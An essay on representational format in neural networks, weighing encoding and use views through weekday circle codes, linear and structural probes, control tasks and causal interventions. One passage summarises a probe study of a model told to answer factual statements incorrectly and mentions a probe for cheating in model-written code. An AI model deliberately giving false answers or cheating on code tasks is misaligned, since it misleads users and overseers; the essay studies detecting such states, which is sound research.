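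Some models, including GPT-2, use an older step called LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. The activations $(1,2,3)$ and $(6,7,8)$ are 8.66 apart, but both become $(-1,0,1)$ after the subtraction. Ashkboos and colleagues convert such a model to RMS normalisation by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The model's outputs stay the same, but the distance between activations that differ only in their mean drops to zero. For GPT-2, then, it makes more sense to measure distances after removing each activation's mean.

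The reply also works only at some places in a network. An attention head adds up value vectors contributed by each token and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that the output matrix can undo any invertible change to the value vectors, so the original argument applies there in full. Yao and colleagues found freedom in queries and keys too, but many models narrow it by using rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations that remain free are separate rotations of each pair. Distances between queries are still arbitrary, though, because the keys can offset any stretching of a pair.

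A nonlinearity limits which invertible matrices a later layer can undo. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out these limits for each common nonlinearity. A sigmoid allows only reorderings of the neurons. ReLU also allows each neuron to be stretched by its own positive factor, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. So a ReLU layer blocks most rotations but permits the matrix that changed the distances from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1. They also transformed a layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less when the transformation only reordered and stretched neurons than when it was a random rotation.

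| Place in the network | Changes that later weights can undo | Are ratios of distances fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMS normalisation | Rotations, reflections, one overall scale | Yes |
| Value vectors in an attention head | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering neurons, stretching each one | No |
| Hidden layer with sigmoid | Reordering neurons | Yes |

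Normalisation therefore means that distances in the residual stream aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they matter to anything the network does, as the example of the network whose consumers distinguish only seven points illustrates. A defender of the use view can accept everything in the table, because normalisation is something consumers do to an activation before reading it. They could also propose measuring the distance between two activations by how differently a consumer responds to them, and a change of coordinates wouldn't affect that measure.

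### Adding and removing consumers

A more serious problem for the use view is that format would depend on what happens elsewhere in the network. Suppose that only one attention head, in layer 20, uses the distances between the representations of days at layer 5. If engineers delete that head, then on this view the representations lose their metric format, although every activation at layer 5 stays the same for every input. If someone later adds another component that uses the distances, the format comes back.

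Waszek finds the same consequence in Simon's work with Jill Larkin on diagrams. People trained in geometry see at a glance which angles in a drawing are alternate interior angles (the equal angles formed when a line crosses two parallel lines), while beginners have to work it out. Because experts have a fast operation that beginners lack, one drawing counts as two representations in Simon's sense. Waszek concludes that Simon's method compares representations only together with a particular way of using them. Waszek accepts this in psychology, as long as researchers study mental representations only through response times and other behaviour, but not for diagrams on paper, which we can examine directly. Researchers can likewise record and compare activations without knowing how the network uses them, so it seems odd to say that two identical sets of activations differ in format.

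A defender of the use view can consistently accept that the drawing has one format for the expert and another for the beginner. But formats were attractive partly because they explained why a new consumer trained on red and blue squares generalises to triangles with the sum code and not with the pair code. A format that begins only when the consumer starts to use the code cannot explain why learning to use it was easy.

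### Which comes first

The same difficulty arises for efficiency. The archivists can find a file quickly by name, and the natural explanation is that the files, or an index to them, are in alphabetical order. But if being an alphabetical representation just means allowing quick searches by name, that explanation is circular.

Waszek shows that Simon wavered on this point. Simon sometimes described a representation as a way of organising data together with a set of fast operations, and suggested that the organisation requires certain operations, as a list requires one that finds the next item. Waszek argues that this leads to a dilemma. If "organised as a list" only means that finding the next item is fast, the organisation adds nothing. If it means something more concrete, such as each item storing the memory address of its successor, then whether the operation is fast depends on the machine.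 A computer that looks things up by content instead of by address would have different fast operations for the same stored data.

Simon could not accept the concrete option, because he wanted one account to cover minds, computers and drawings. Interpretability researchers don't need such a broad account, because they usually study one architecture at a time. Given that architecture, the encoding does explain which operations take little computation. For example, the 44 sets of days that a threshold can pick out follow from the positions of seven points in a plane and the fact that the later computation takes weighted sums, but this explanation starts from the encoding rather than from the operations.

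Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define format by the transformations that vehicles *can* undergo, which may seem to avoid these problems. Format is then a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and the representations of days at layer 5 could likewise keep their metric format after the engineers delete the head, because a suitable consumer could still use the distances. This would also explain why the new consumer learns easily.

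However, a disposition to support certain transformations needs a basis, just as a glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani take this basis to be the nature of the vehicles. In *Frames of Discovery*, they note that ink on paper is hard to overwrite cleanly, whereas text in computer memory is not, so the physical medium limits what can be done with a representation. In a neural network, the basis would be the arrangement of the activations, which is what the encoding theorist was already describing.

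Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani do not think the arrangement alone determines the format, though. In a footnote, they point out that voltages in a digital computer vary continuously, but downstream components respond only to two ranges of voltage, so the only relevant difference is between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, if every consumer of the circle code distinguishes only seven points, the vehicle has seven possible values and its position in the plane is irrelevant. But its position matters again if we ask what a different consumer could do with the activations.

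On this view, a representation's format depends on which later computations we count as its consumers. If we count only the network's actual consumers, the days on the circle have no metric format, and deleting or adding a head can change the format of any activation. If we count any consumer that takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, the circle code and the one-hot code have different formats whatever the network does with them. If we count any computation, the two codes support the same operations, because each can be converted into the other.

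## The view that format needs structure that later computations use

The encoding view relies on consumers' operations to determine which relations among activations count, and the use view relies on the arrangement of activations to explain why some operations are easy. An obvious response is to combine the views, so that an activation has a metric format only if distances between activations match distances between contents and some consumer's processing depends on that match. Neither of the two weekday networks then has a metric format at the layer in question, because the circle has the right distances but nothing uses them, and the other network uses distances that its one-hot activations don't yet have.

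The same goes for compositional structure. If a network has the sum code for coloured shapes, but every consumer stores a separate response for each of the four objects, the format is not compositional on this view.

### Organised families and structural representation

This view needs an account of what it takes for processing to depend on a structure. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, distinguishes two cases that philosophers often conflate. A bath thermometer shows a patch of colour that gets redder as the water gets hotter and bluer as it cools. Similar colours stand for similar temperatures, so the colours form an organised family. But the thermometer shows only one colour at a time, and no relation between parts of the patch represents anything. A map shows many places at once, and the distance between two dots represents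 the distance between two places. Shea reserves the term "structural representation" for cases like the map, where a relation between vehicles (here, the dots) represents a relation between the things they stand for.

Some families of signals are not even organised. Paul Revere's signal for the arrival of the British army was one lantern if it came by land and two if by sea, and the number of lanterns had no further significance. Shea calls such a system nominal. If the brightness of a lantern had signalled the size of the army, the signals would have formed an organised family.

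These cases differ in how much a causal description of the processing has to include. Suppose that the firing rates of two neurons represent numbers of objects, and a third neuron fires at the sum of their rates. The description has to include the rates, and similar rates are treated similarly, but it doesn't have to include how one neuron's rate compares with the other's, so the rates are only organised. Place cells are probably different. When a rat plans a route, chains of these cells fire in turn, and the brain can pick the shortest route by picking the shortest chain. In this case, one cell activating another represents that two places are close together.

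This view helps answer whether a model whose vectors for the seven days form a circle has one rule or seven separate entries, a question the encoding view left open. Shea, following Elisabeth Camp, looks at the mechanism. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, and each call could have its own mechanism. Honeybees have one mechanism that turns the number of waggles in a dance into a flight distance, so a bee would respond correctly to a four-waggle dance for nectar 400 metres away even if nectar had never been at that distance while the system evolved. By this standard, the seven vectors follow one rule if later computations handle them all in the same way.

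The network whose later computations only distinguish the seven points fails that test. Shea says that when later processing divides activation space into regions and ignores variation within each, the regions are symbols in the sense that it matters only whether two of them are the same. Similarly, the name "Pam" is more like "Sam" than "Zadie", but that likeness has no bearing on whom the names refer to.

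*Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* objects that Shea's notion of structural representation may be stricter than the usual one in the mind sciences. It gives an alternative from Gallistel (1990), which requires a relation among the representatives that mirrors the one in the world but does not require the mirroring relation to carry content. By itself, this weaker requirement would make the circle code structural even if no consumer ever compared two days.

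### Relations that attention can use

A rotation that turns the activation for Monday into the one for Wednesday works on one activation at a time, so it can make the circle code organised but not structural in Shea's sense. The code is structural only if the network compares activations. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention lets transformers do this.

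An attention head gives every pair of tokens a score. For activations $x$ and $y$ at two positions, the score is essentially

$$x^\top M y,$$

where the matrix $M$ combines the head's query and key weights. Suppose a text mentions two days, the model uses the circle code, and $M$ is the identity matrix. For days $n$ steps apart, the score is $\cos(2\pi n/7)$, which is 1 for the same day, 0.623 for neighbours, −0.223 for days two apart and −0.901 for days three apart. The head has worked out how close the two days are, and later layers can act on the result. Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network, which compresses a text into a single running vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of individual words. (It might learn to approximate one, but the architecture doesn't supply it.)

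Scores like these don't by themselves show that a head is using distances between activations. With the one-hot code, $x^\top M y$ picks one entry out of a 7 × 7 table. If the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\cos(2\pi(i-j)/7)$, the head produces the same scores as with the circle code, even though the activations for different days are all equally far apart. The cyclic order of the days is then in the head's weights. The one-hot code does let the head compute more sets of scores, because $M$ then has 49 entries and can give each pair of days any score, while with the circle code it has only four entries.

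Mallory also distinguishes the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those that operations on it are sensitive to, and associates format with the second set. For example, the circle has two dimensions, but a consumer might read only the horizontal coordinate. If Monday is at angle zero, this consumer gets the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Adding dimensions to the code would help only if the consumer had an operation sensitive to them. This is why Mallory rejects Maley's claim that structural representation is just analog representation. Mallory counts an analog code as structural only when a computation acts on the relations between its vehicles, however many dimensions the code has.

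Mallory concludes that transformers have several vehicles and several formats. On this view, directions in activation space carry content, and so do the relations between activations that attention picks up. Some tokenisation schemes are purely nominal, while other parts of the model have an analog or structural format. Klein thinks transformers have list-like formats at most. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a list of vectors could hold a circle in one subspace and arbitrary labels in another.

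### When a language model exploits a structure

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets out what would show that a model uses a structure. The paper is mainly about content, specifically whether a model trained only on text can represent colours and places or only words. Because matches between structures are so easy to find, Williams requires the model to exploit the match, and divides this requirement into two conditions.

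The first is causal sensitivity, which means that processing has to respond to the relation among the internal states, not just to the states themselves. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Their hues might happen to mirror some relation in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in hue, so the hues don't represent that relation. Replacing the activation for "Monday" with the one for "Friday" would change the answer both in a network that rotates a circle and in one that looks each day up in a table, so a changed answer doesn't show that the network is sensitive to the relation.

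Williams finds partial evidence of sensitivity to a relation in a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues. When their models answered a question about Poland's capital, some layers added a vector that moved the prediction from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the models processed other countries moved "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model may compute the offset between France and Paris from an example in the prompt and then apply it to Poland. If so, a relation between two activations would causally affect the output, but the study doesn't establish that the model works this way.

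The second condition, success relevance, is that the model does well at its task because its internal structure matches the external one. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not explain how the frog catches flies. A similar problem arises for language models. A 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between models' activations for colour words and the similarities between the colours. But people's use of colour words also reflects those similarities, so the models might be relying only on patterns of word use.

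To tell these apart, a researcher has to know what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital, but it is still the most likely next word. Williams argues that training history determines which standard applies. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. Later training on human ratings can reward answers for being true or helpful, so tracking the truth can become part of the model's task.

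Williams proposes an experiment in which researchers adjust the activations to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, separately adjust them to fit the statistics of words, and see which change improves performance more. The two structures differ, since text probably pairs "Australia" with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Chen and colleagues did roughly half of this in a 2023 study. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from activations in DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations away from the positions the probes associated with the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. But Chen and colleagues didn't test a rival structure based on word statistics, and they scored answers by their truth, which Williams considers the wrong standard for models that had only learned to predict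 text.

### How much use is enough

An internal structure's role in a model's success helps to decide what the structure represents, but it's less clear that format requires such a role. Suppose a model has noisy weekday activations arranged in a circle, and it often answers "Tuesday" when the right answer is "Monday" but hardly ever answers "Thursday". The closeness of Monday and Tuesday on the circle would explain these errors, even if it never helped the model get an answer right. Also, if format depended on contributing to success, two networks with identical weights could have different formats because they were trained on different tasks. It seems better to use the task to help determine content and to require only causal sensitivity for format.

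Causal sensitivity alone is an easy test to pass, however, because a lookup also responds to an activation's position when it identifies which of the seven points it has received. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon report a related argument about the brain by John Krakauer and William Ramsey, who hold that an explanation can often treat a neural state as a mere causal link, and that evidence for a representation should include how higher-level computations use the state.

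Shea's requirement of uniform treatment is stricter because it concerns the kind of sensitivity a consumer has, not the amount. A rotation that moves every day forward by two and a lookup that stores the same seven answers agree at the seven exact points. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the rotation gives a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, whereas the lookup gives one or the other. This difference can matter in ordinary runs because the activations for "Monday" vary from one sentence to the next, and a rotation passes that variation on while a lookup discards it.

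Even a rotation strictly needs only equal steps between consecutive days, so it works just as well on the code that puts them two places apart on the circle. Having neighbouring days close together matters only when an activation is slightly off, because a small error then leads to an adjacent day. Finding a circle and a later computation that rotates it is therefore good evidence of an organised family, but not of a computation that uses distances as such.

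### Four versions of the weekday code

The table shows whether the activation has a metric format according to each view. Rotation counts here as a use of metric structure. In the last case, one consumer is an attention head that compares two days by their dot product, and the other is a lookup.

| Case | Encoding view | Use view | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circle read by a lookup that ignores distance | Yes | No | No |
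| A one-hot code that the next layer maps onto a circle before rotating it | Not yet, but yes once it is on the circle | Yes | Not yet, but yes once it is on the circle |
| A circle that the next layer rotates directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A circle that one consumer uses and another ignores | Yes | Yes for the first consumer, no for the second | Yes for the first consumer, or yes overall if one user is enough |

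On all three views, the circle that the next layer rotates directly has a metric format, so finding such a circle in a real network would not help us choose between them. If rotation did not count as a use of distance, then on the use view and the combined view the circle would not have a metric format, and neither would anything in the one-hot case.

### Does unused structure count?

The encoding view and the combined view differ on whether the circle's unused structure counts as part of the format when only a lookup reads the circle. The best argument for counting it is that it explains why a new consumer would learn some tasks easily. Defenders of the combined view can reply with Shea's distinction between what is useable and what the system actually uses. The distances on the circle are useable, which explains the easy learning, but they don't become part of the format until something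 uses them.

Choosing between the combined view and the encoding view is partly a decision about how to use the word "format", but it also affects what a researcher should expect after reading that a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. On the combined view, rearranging the seven points while keeping them distinct should disturb some later computation, unless that computation changes to match. The claim would still be true on the encoding view if the rearrangement disturbed nothing.

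### Can researchers identify use without assuming an encoding?

Whether the network in the one-hot case uses a circle depends on which intermediate steps count as representations. One 2 × 7 matrix places the days on a circle, and a 2 × 2 rotation moves each day forward by two. If there is no nonlinearity between them, the network can instead store their product, another 2 × 7 matrix, which sends Monday straight to Wednesday's position. The unrotated circle then never appears in the activations, and nothing in the product shows that a rotation took place.

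Measuring the distance between activations by how differently a consumer responds to them doesn't solve this. By that measure, Monday and Tuesday are 0.868 apart in the one-hot code too, so the one-hot code meets both of the combined view's requirements and the combined view becomes the use view. To stay distinct from the use view, the combined view needs a measure of distance that doesn't depend on the particular consumer. RMS normalisation provides one for the residual stream, up to an overall scale. Value vectors have no such measure, because later weights can undo any invertible matrix applied to them. An invertible matrix can't turn the circle into seven equidistant points, so the circle would still differ from the one-hot code. But it can flatten the circle into an ellipse so thin that Tuesday is closer to Sunday than to Monday.

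Shea faces a similar worry, that under a suitable assignment of contents almost any process could count as almost any computation. Shea replies that the vehicles' similarities must play a part in the causal dynamics, and that the contents must be things the vehicles already correlate with or correspond to in structure. More than one assignment can still meet these conditions. If the firing rates of two neurons track both the number of objects and their surface area, a third neuron that adds the rates is suited to computing either total, and which one it computes depends on the system's task. On this account, researchers need some facts about the encoding before they can say what a consumer is using.

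### Does an activation have a single format?

Different parts of one activation can clearly have different formats, and Mallory's pluralism requires little more than that. Shea describes a harder case, in which a single pattern is symbolic in one respect but not in another. Suppose that separate regions of activation space represent different individuals, and that the regions are arranged along a line from least to most dominant. Only the region matters for identifying the individual, while position along the line matters for how dominant they are, provided that some later computation relies on that position.

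The circle with two consumers goes further, because both consumers treat the same seven points as representing the same seven days. An encoding theorist would say that the circle has one format, which one consumer uses and the other does not. On the combined view, it seems more natural to say that the days are in a metric format for the attention head and a nominal one for the lookup. If one consumer that uses the circle's metric structure were enough to make the format metric for every consumer, adding such a head in layer 20 would change the format of what the lookup reads in layer 6. If formats are relative to consumers in this way, the claim that a model represents the days on a circle must specify which later computation it concerns.

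## What a successful probe shows about structure

Evidence that a model represents the days on a circle often comes from a linear probe. Researchers train it to predict each day's position on the circle from the model's activations, and then find that it also works on new sentences. They might take its success to support any of three claims:

- The activations carry information about which day it is.
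- The encoding has a circular structure.
- The network uses that structure.

A successful probe by itself supports only the claim about information. The encoding view also requires evidence of structure, and the combined view requires evidence of both structure and use.

### Reading a circle out of a code that has none

A linear probe can recover the circle coordinates perfectly from the one-hot code, even though that code places all seven days equally far apart. The probe is the 2 × 7 matrix that converts the one-hot code into the circle coordinates. Other matrices would place the days on a spiral, or on a circle in a random order, just as accurately. A linear probe can also recover any of these arrangements perfectly from any seven linearly independent activations.

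Testing on new sentences doesn't solve this, because every day already appears in the training data. A stricter test leaves one day out of training. Suppose a probe without a constant term starts with all its weights at zero and trains on Monday to Saturday. In the one-hot code, Sunday's coordinate is zero in every training example, so its weights stay at zero. The probe therefore outputs $(0,0)$ for Sunday, which is the centre of the circle and equally far from all seven days. In the circle code, any two training days are enough to determine the probe's four weights, so it also puts Sunday in the right place.

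| Code | Fit to the six training days | Prediction for Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | Perfect | The centre of the circle |
| Circle | Perfect | Exactly right |
| Circle squashed into an ellipse | Perfect | Exactly right |
| Circle coordinates followed by one-hot coordinates | Perfect | Right direction, 71% of the way out from the centre |

A linear probe can recover a circle from an ellipse, however thin, because it can undo the squashing. A successful probe therefore shows that the representation contains a linear image of the circle, but not that distances in the representation match distances in the calendar. To make a claim about distances, a researcher has to measure them in the activations, at a place in the network where the architecture gives them a definite meaning.

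The last row is probably the most realistic, since a model is likely to store facts about each day as well as its place in the week. If the circle has radius $c$ and the one-hot part has size $d$, the probe places Sunday at

$$\frac{2.5c^2}{2.5c^2+d^2}$$

of the correct distance from the centre. The test therefore gives a matter of degree, and the prediction shrinks towards the centre as the part specific to each day grows.

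### Holding out a colour and shape

The same test distinguishes the two codes for coloured shapes. Suppose a probe is trained to output 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones, using every object except the blue triangle. In the sum code, the blue triangle's vector equals the blue square's plus the red triangle's minus the red square's. Any linear probe that fits those three objects must output $-1+1-1=-1$ for the blue triangle, which is correct. In the pair code, the blue triangle has a coordinate that was zero throughout training, so the probe outputs 0. If the probe also learns a constant and otherwise keeps its weights small, it outputs 1/3 and classifies the triangle as red. Researchers can run the same kind of test on language models by holding out combinations of words and grammatical roles.

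The sum code also makes some probes fail. No linear probe can separate the red square and blue triangle from the red triangle and blue square, because the vectors in each pair add up to $(1,1,1,1)$. There are 16 ways to give each of the four objects one of two labels, and a linear probe with a constant term can reproduce all 16 from the pair code but only 14 from the sum code. If a probe succeeds at every labelling someone tries, there is reason to doubt that its success on any one of them reveals structure.

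### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing about language predicts the labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

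Hewitt and Liang made control tasks for parts of speech and for the grammatical links between words. They found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. First-layer probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than second-layer probes, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an accompanying post, adds that complex neural probes can memorise many labels regardless of the representation's linguistic properties.

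Control tasks help show whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation or the probe's own capacity. They help little with the days of the week, because there are only seven labels to memorise. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found this problem in BERT, another early language model. For quantifiers such as "every" and "some", selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task) was close to zero because there were so few pairs to memorise. Longer phrases had so many combinations that the control probes did no better than chance, so selectivity was just accuracy minus a constant. Leaving a day out of the probe's training data avoids the problem, because the probe cannot memorise the position of a day it hasn't seen.

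### A structural probe for syntax trees

Most probes predict a label for each word. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested a claim about geometry. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. The probe is a single matrix $B$, trained so that

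$$\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

is close to the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are their activations. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distance in the formula because it worked better in practice, but there is also a geometric reason for it. In "The dog chased cats", the tree links "The" to "dog", "dog" to "chased" and "cats" to "chased". If each link has its own perpendicular direction, the words can be placed at $(1,1,0)$ for "The", $(1,0,0)$ for "dog", $(0,0,0)$ for "chased" and $(0,0,1)$ for "cats". The squared distance between "The" and "cats" is then 3, the number of links between them. Unsquared distances can't match the number of links in every tree. If three words all depend on one verb, each should be 1 from the verb and 2 from the others, so the verb would have to be the midpoint of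 all three pairs, which is impossible.

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on new sentences from a collection of parsed newspaper text. They rebuilt each tree from the predicted distances and calculated the percentage of correct links. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Source of the predictions | Correct links | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
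| Linking each word to its neighbour, with no network | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors before it adds any context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after one untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The untrained layer is the same size as ELMo's first layer, so the 17-point gap between them must come from ELMo's training, not the probe's capacity. Since the test sentences were also new, this is much better evidence of structure than a probe that fits seven days. Increasing the output of $B$ beyond 64 or 128 dimensions brought no improvement, although the activations had 768 or 1,024.

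The evidence for metric structure is still limited. To rebuild a tree, the probe only has to get the closest links right. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes an alternative probe with the same parameters whose training rewards only the correct tree, whatever the other distances are. The rank correlation covers every pair of words, but it tests only the order of the distances, not their proportions. $B$ can also stretch the activations and discard most of their dimensions, so two words that are close after the transformation could be far apart in the residual stream.

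According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), a single linear probe recovered tree distances in all the languages tested with a multilingual version of BERT, which strengthens the claim about structure. But in most languages the probe did better with one standard for drawing dependency trees than with a rival, so the scores depend partly on the linguist's choice of standard. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) extends Hewitt and Manning's linear probe. Nonlinear probes may find more, but their success is weaker evidence of structure, because a flexible enough function can produce any set of distances from distinct activations.

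Squared distances are also the same in both directions, and *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that they are not designed to capture each link's direction and type as well as its presence. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether such probes detect abstract syntax at all or rely on cues such as how far apart two words are in the sentence. Reliance on such cues is a serious possibility, because linking neighbouring words already gets almost half the links right.

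Hewitt and Manning did not test whether BERT uses these distances. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) distinguishes properties present in a model's representations from those the model uses in its original task. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues measured this difference by removing the information a probe had found and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

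### A perfect number line that does nothing

Geiger and colleagues give a small network in which the gap between structure and use is complete. It takes three whole numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and computes three hidden values:

$$i+j, \qquad i+j+k, \qquad k.$$

The output is the second hidden value, and the other two have an output weight of zero. For the input $(1,2,3)$, the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

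Probing shows that the network's first hidden value is always exactly $i+j$ and its third is exactly $k$, but the first value doesn't affect the output. Replacing it with 9, or any other number, leaves the output at 6. The probing results therefore don't establish that the network first adds $i$ and $j$ and then adds $k$, although they seem to support that guess.

Testing the probe on held-out values wouldn't reveal the problem either. A probe trained only on sums up to 10 would correctly read a sum of 15, because the hidden values have exactly the order and spacing of a number line. The encoding view implies that the network represents $i+j$ in a metric format, but the use view and the combined view don't.

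Geiger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their probes recovered the logical relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location they examined, and correcting for selectivity made no real difference. Swapping activations between examples showed that only a few of those locations stored the relation in a way that affected the model's answers.

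### Harding's criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

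A successful probe is enough to establish information. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z\mid h)$ is what remains once we know the activation. A probe's expected prediction loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information. Seven equally common days have an uncertainty of $\log_2 7\approx 2.81$ bits, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 2.51. But the one-hot code and the circle code both carry all 2.81 bits, and so does any other code that gives each day its own vector.

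Harding would test whether the system uses the information by changing the activation so that probes for the property give less certain predictions, while probes for other properties give nearly the same ones. If the system's output gets worse, the system was using the information. The change has to affect every probe that plausibly approximates how later layers extract the property, since otherwise those layers might recover it another way.

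Testing for misrepresentation requires changing the activation in the other direction. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher would change the activation until the probes classified the word as a noun. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, that would support the explanation that misrepresenting "waltzes" caused the error.

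These criteria can establish what a state represents, but not the format of the representation. Removing or correcting the day would affect a model's answers in the same way whether the next layer rotates a circle or looks up each day in a table. Harding's account is meant only to explain when a state represents a property, so this limit isn't a flaw in it.

Format matters only in choosing which probes are plausible, and that choice depends on the architecture of the later layers. Harding interprets control tasks as a way of narrowing the choice, on the assumption that later layers don't memorise. But with only seven days of the week to distinguish, later layers could plausibly use a lookup table. One could adapt the test for use by removing only the circular part of the representation and leaving enough information for a lookup table to identify each day. If the network's answers got worse,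 that would be evidence that it uses the circle.

### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe can also find something the network uses but mislead researchers about which parts matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judges factual statements while instructed to answer incorrectly. The probe was a direction in layer 20 that separates true from false statements almost perfectly.

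One study used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to divide a probe into parts. It ranked the features first by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and then by how much a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though chance would give about 2.

They then removed features in groups of 16 and recorded how often the model's answer flipped and how much the probe's output shifted.

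| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output, given how strongly they fire | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe affected its output three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. However, the study found a weaker result than its title suggests. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction had a causal effect. The most effective group of features was chosen using only the probe's output and the activations, not the model's answers. This group had the largest effect on both the probe and behaviour, although Tiwari and colleagues say that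 the two effects run in opposite directions.

The failure is therefore specific to ranking features by direction alone, ignoring how strongly they fire. The main results come from only one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder. The method could not be applied to a second case, a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, because the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal.

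The experiment tests which features influence the answer, but not the structure of the representation. Removing the truth direction could flip answers whether later layers compare the value along that direction with a single threshold or treat some statements as closer to the truth than others.

### When a failed probe is evidence of absence

The best reason to take a failed probe seriously is that the same probe succeeds where the property is known to be present. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered only 26.8% of the links in sentences' syntax trees from ELMo's context-free word vectors, but 77.0% from the next layer. The training sentences and number of dimensions were the same, so a lack of data or a weak probe can't explain the difference. Failure on the context-free vectors is also what we should expect, because a vector that is the same in every sentence cannot record a word's place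 in a particular tree.

Without a comparison like this, a probe's failure may only show that the researcher looked for the wrong property, as when the OthelloGPT probes did poorly on black and white stones but well on the current player's stones and the opponent's. It may also show that the probe was too simple. In the sum code, a linear probe can't separate the red square and blue triangle from the other two objects. All four activations are different, so the information is there, but it isn't encoded linearly. Harding notes that activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a sufficiently flexible probe will find almost any property of it.

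A probe that fails on a held-out day is evidence against a circular structure only if the other six days were enough to reveal one. If the part specific to each day is three times the size of the circle, the probe places a held-out Sunday at 22% of the correct distance from the centre, and a little noise could hide the circle. Researchers can check whether the test would miss a circle by adding an artificial one of known size to the activations and seeing whether the test detects it.

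A probe's failure can also be evidence that a consumer doesn't use the information, if the probe is at least as powerful as that consumer and has had enough training data. If no weighted sum of an activation's coordinates can separate two groups of days, a consumer that takes a single weighted sum can't separate them either. But the rest of a transformer contains many nonlinear steps and draws on other token positions, so a linear probe's failure at one position is weak evidence about what the whole network can do.

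## Evidence for metric structure

To show that activations have metric structure, a researcher has to choose a distance between activations and a distance between contents, and show that the two match. On the use view and the combined view, some consumer must also respond to the distance between activations. Most published evidence is about shapes such as circles, helices and curves, and showing that a shape exists is much easier than showing that the network relies on it.

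### Choosing a distance between contents

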